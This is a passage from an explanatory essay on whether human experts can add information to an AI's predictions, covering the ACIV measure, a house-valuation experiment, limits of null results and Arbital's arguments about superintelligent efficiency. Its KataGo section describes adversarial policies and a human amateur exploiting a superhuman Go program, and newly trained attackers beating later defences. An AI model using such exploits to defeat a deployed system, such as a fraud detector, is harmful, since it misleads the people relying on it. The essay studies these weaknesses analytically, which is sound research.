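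Researchers estimate the ACIV by fitting one model that predicts the outcome from D and another that predicts it from both D and V. For each case, they find the best decision according to each model's probabilities and compare the payoffs. The ACIV is the average difference. Guo and colleagues advise testing the models on cases not used to fit them and checking their calibration, because the calculation treats the models' probabilities as correct.

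In one application, 421 people guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first on their own and then with an AI's valuation. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers labelled two of them (the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials) "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would struggle to use them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four undisguised facts. The table compares the two AIs.

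| | AI with six facts | AI with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the AI alone | 14.3% | 14.5% |
| ACIV: possible reduction in error beyond the best use of people's guesses | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Actual reduction in people's error, no explanation | 6.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Actual reduction in people's error, with highlights | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |

The AIs were about equally accurate, but the one with six facts had more than twice as much information to add to people's guesses. Without an explanation, people improved by about the same amount with either AI. They did clearly better with the more informative one only when the researchers highlighted the facts that gave it information people's guesses lacked. So people's performance with the AIs could hide a large difference in how much information each AI could add, just as failed overrides can hide the information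 an expert could add.

The actual reductions are larger than the ACIVs because they are measured from people's raw guesses, while the ACIV is measured from the best use of those guesses. The researchers also built the difference between the AIs into the experiment, so the experiment shows that the measure can detect such a difference, but not how often one arises in practice.

### What a null result leaves open

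Even a large, well-designed test can detect only the knowledge that experts express. Guo and colleagues assume that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. In their X-ray study, they reduced each radiologist's report to a label of positive, negative or uncertain. The labels were still informative, but a null result would have been hard to interpret, because the labels might have left out the useful details in the reports.

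A null result also applies only to the experts in the study, and only to what each of them knows separately. Guo and colleagues give a simple example with two coin tosses, where the outcome is whether the coins land differently. If two experts each see a different coin, neither alone can do better than chance, but together they can always predict the outcome. An AI that always gave a probability of 50% would be efficient relative to each expert but do much worse than the pair. Guo and colleagues didn't find such a case in the deepfake data, but one could plausibly arise in a hospital, where a nurse's observation might matter only in light of something the doctor knows.

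An expert with tools is also a different observer from the same expert without them. A radiologist with statistical software, a database of similar cases or a second AI may be able to predict errors that she could not predict unaided. A finding that an AI is efficient relative to unaided radiologists therefore becomes less relevant once radiologists routinely use other AI systems.

A study can also miss predictable mistakes that occur only in rare kinds of cases. If a model makes such a mistake in one case in 1,000, a study with 500 cases has only about a 39% chance of including at least one. Even if it did, the average over all cases would barely change. Researchers can look for these mistakes by collecting unusual cases, but they first need some idea of what to look for.

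### The amateur who beat KataGo

KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, had a weakness of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to exploit the same weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help during play.

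At the start of an even game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at close to 50%. Anyone who knew what Pelrine could do would have given a much lower estimate, so KataGo's estimates weren't efficient relative to him. But he could predict the error only after a computer search had revealed it. Strong players had been using KataGo for years, and if researchers had asked them in 2022 to correct its play in ordinary games, their corrections would probably have added little.

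KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Arbital advises ordinary players to treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, which means accepting that they won't find a better move by thinking about the board themselves. This is still good advice for almost any position. The KataGo result shows that players can be right to defer to a program in ordinary play even if it has a weakness that an amateur can learn to exploit.

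A Go player can steer the game toward positions that the program handles badly, whereas patients don't choose their symptoms to fool a hospital's model. A similar weakness in a medical AI might therefore do little harm on average. It would matter more in a bank's fraud detector, because criminals have good reason to look for it.

### Could an AI correct itself?

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient because it should be able to find and apply any correction that a person can. This argument doesn't rely on any test. A comment under the Arbital article turns it into a short proof. Suppose a superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about and is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and it would already have corrected it.

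The proof assumes, without justification, that a system better than people at predicting errors can predict every error that people can. Alur and colleagues' inaccurate expert could still help to predict the algorithm's errors, because she had information that the algorithm lacked.

The argument does work if the AI has all the information behind the person's judgment and uses it perfectly. Let I stand for everything the AI knows, and suppose its prediction A is the true average outcome given I. If the person's judgment H depends only on facts included in I, plus random noise, then H adds nothing for someone who already knows I:

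E[Y | I, H] = E[Y | I] = A

Averaging over all cases with the same A and H gives E[Y | A, H] = A, which is the equation for efficiency. But if H also depends on a fact outside I, such as a patient's answer to a question about blood thinners, the first equality can fail. A more intelligent AI might realise it should ask the question, but it can't make the doctor's correction until it gets the answer.

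The argument is more convincing for Yudkowsky's example of a star than for a hospital, because doctors learn things about their patients that no one has recorded, while nobody has private information about how many hydrogen atoms a star contains.

Even an AI that has the same information may not use it perfectly. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any person or institution uses. An AI has to learn from its errors to correct a bias that isn't obvious from its existing data. Many AI models don't learn during use, so a bias that a nurse notices in March may still be there in June. Others may never receive data on the relevant outcomes, as when a judge detains defendants whom an algorithm would have released.

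Learning can also be slow. Suppose a program's house valuations are 2% too low on average, and its individual errors have a standard deviation of 20%. After 400 sales, its average error would have a standard error of 1%, so the bias would be barely distinguishable from chance. An estate agent who knows that prices have risen by 2% since the program's last update can correct the bias immediately.

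### Whether AI safety depends on efficiency

Another comment under the Arbital article questions how much depends on whether an AI is efficient. The commenter may be the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but online copies of the page don't give a name. The commenter had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency, which they take to mean roughly being smarter than people in every way. Most arguments concern systems that are smarter in some ways, and the commenter sees no reason for the safety problem to change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way.

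A reply, also unsigned, defends the concept on the grounds that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and that it gives a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will make a mistake they can see. It concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. It also suggests that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't be superhuman at it. KataGo is a good counterexample from Go, since it was superhuman against normal opponents but still had a predictable weakness.

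The first commenter seems right that an AI can be dangerous without being efficient. A system that outperforms people at most things could do great harm even if someone could predict a few of its errors, much as KataGo could beat almost everyone despite its weakness. But the commenter does agree that efficiency is a fundamental threshold for "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful", which is the main question for a hospital or court deciding whether human overseers can still improve on an AI's predictions.
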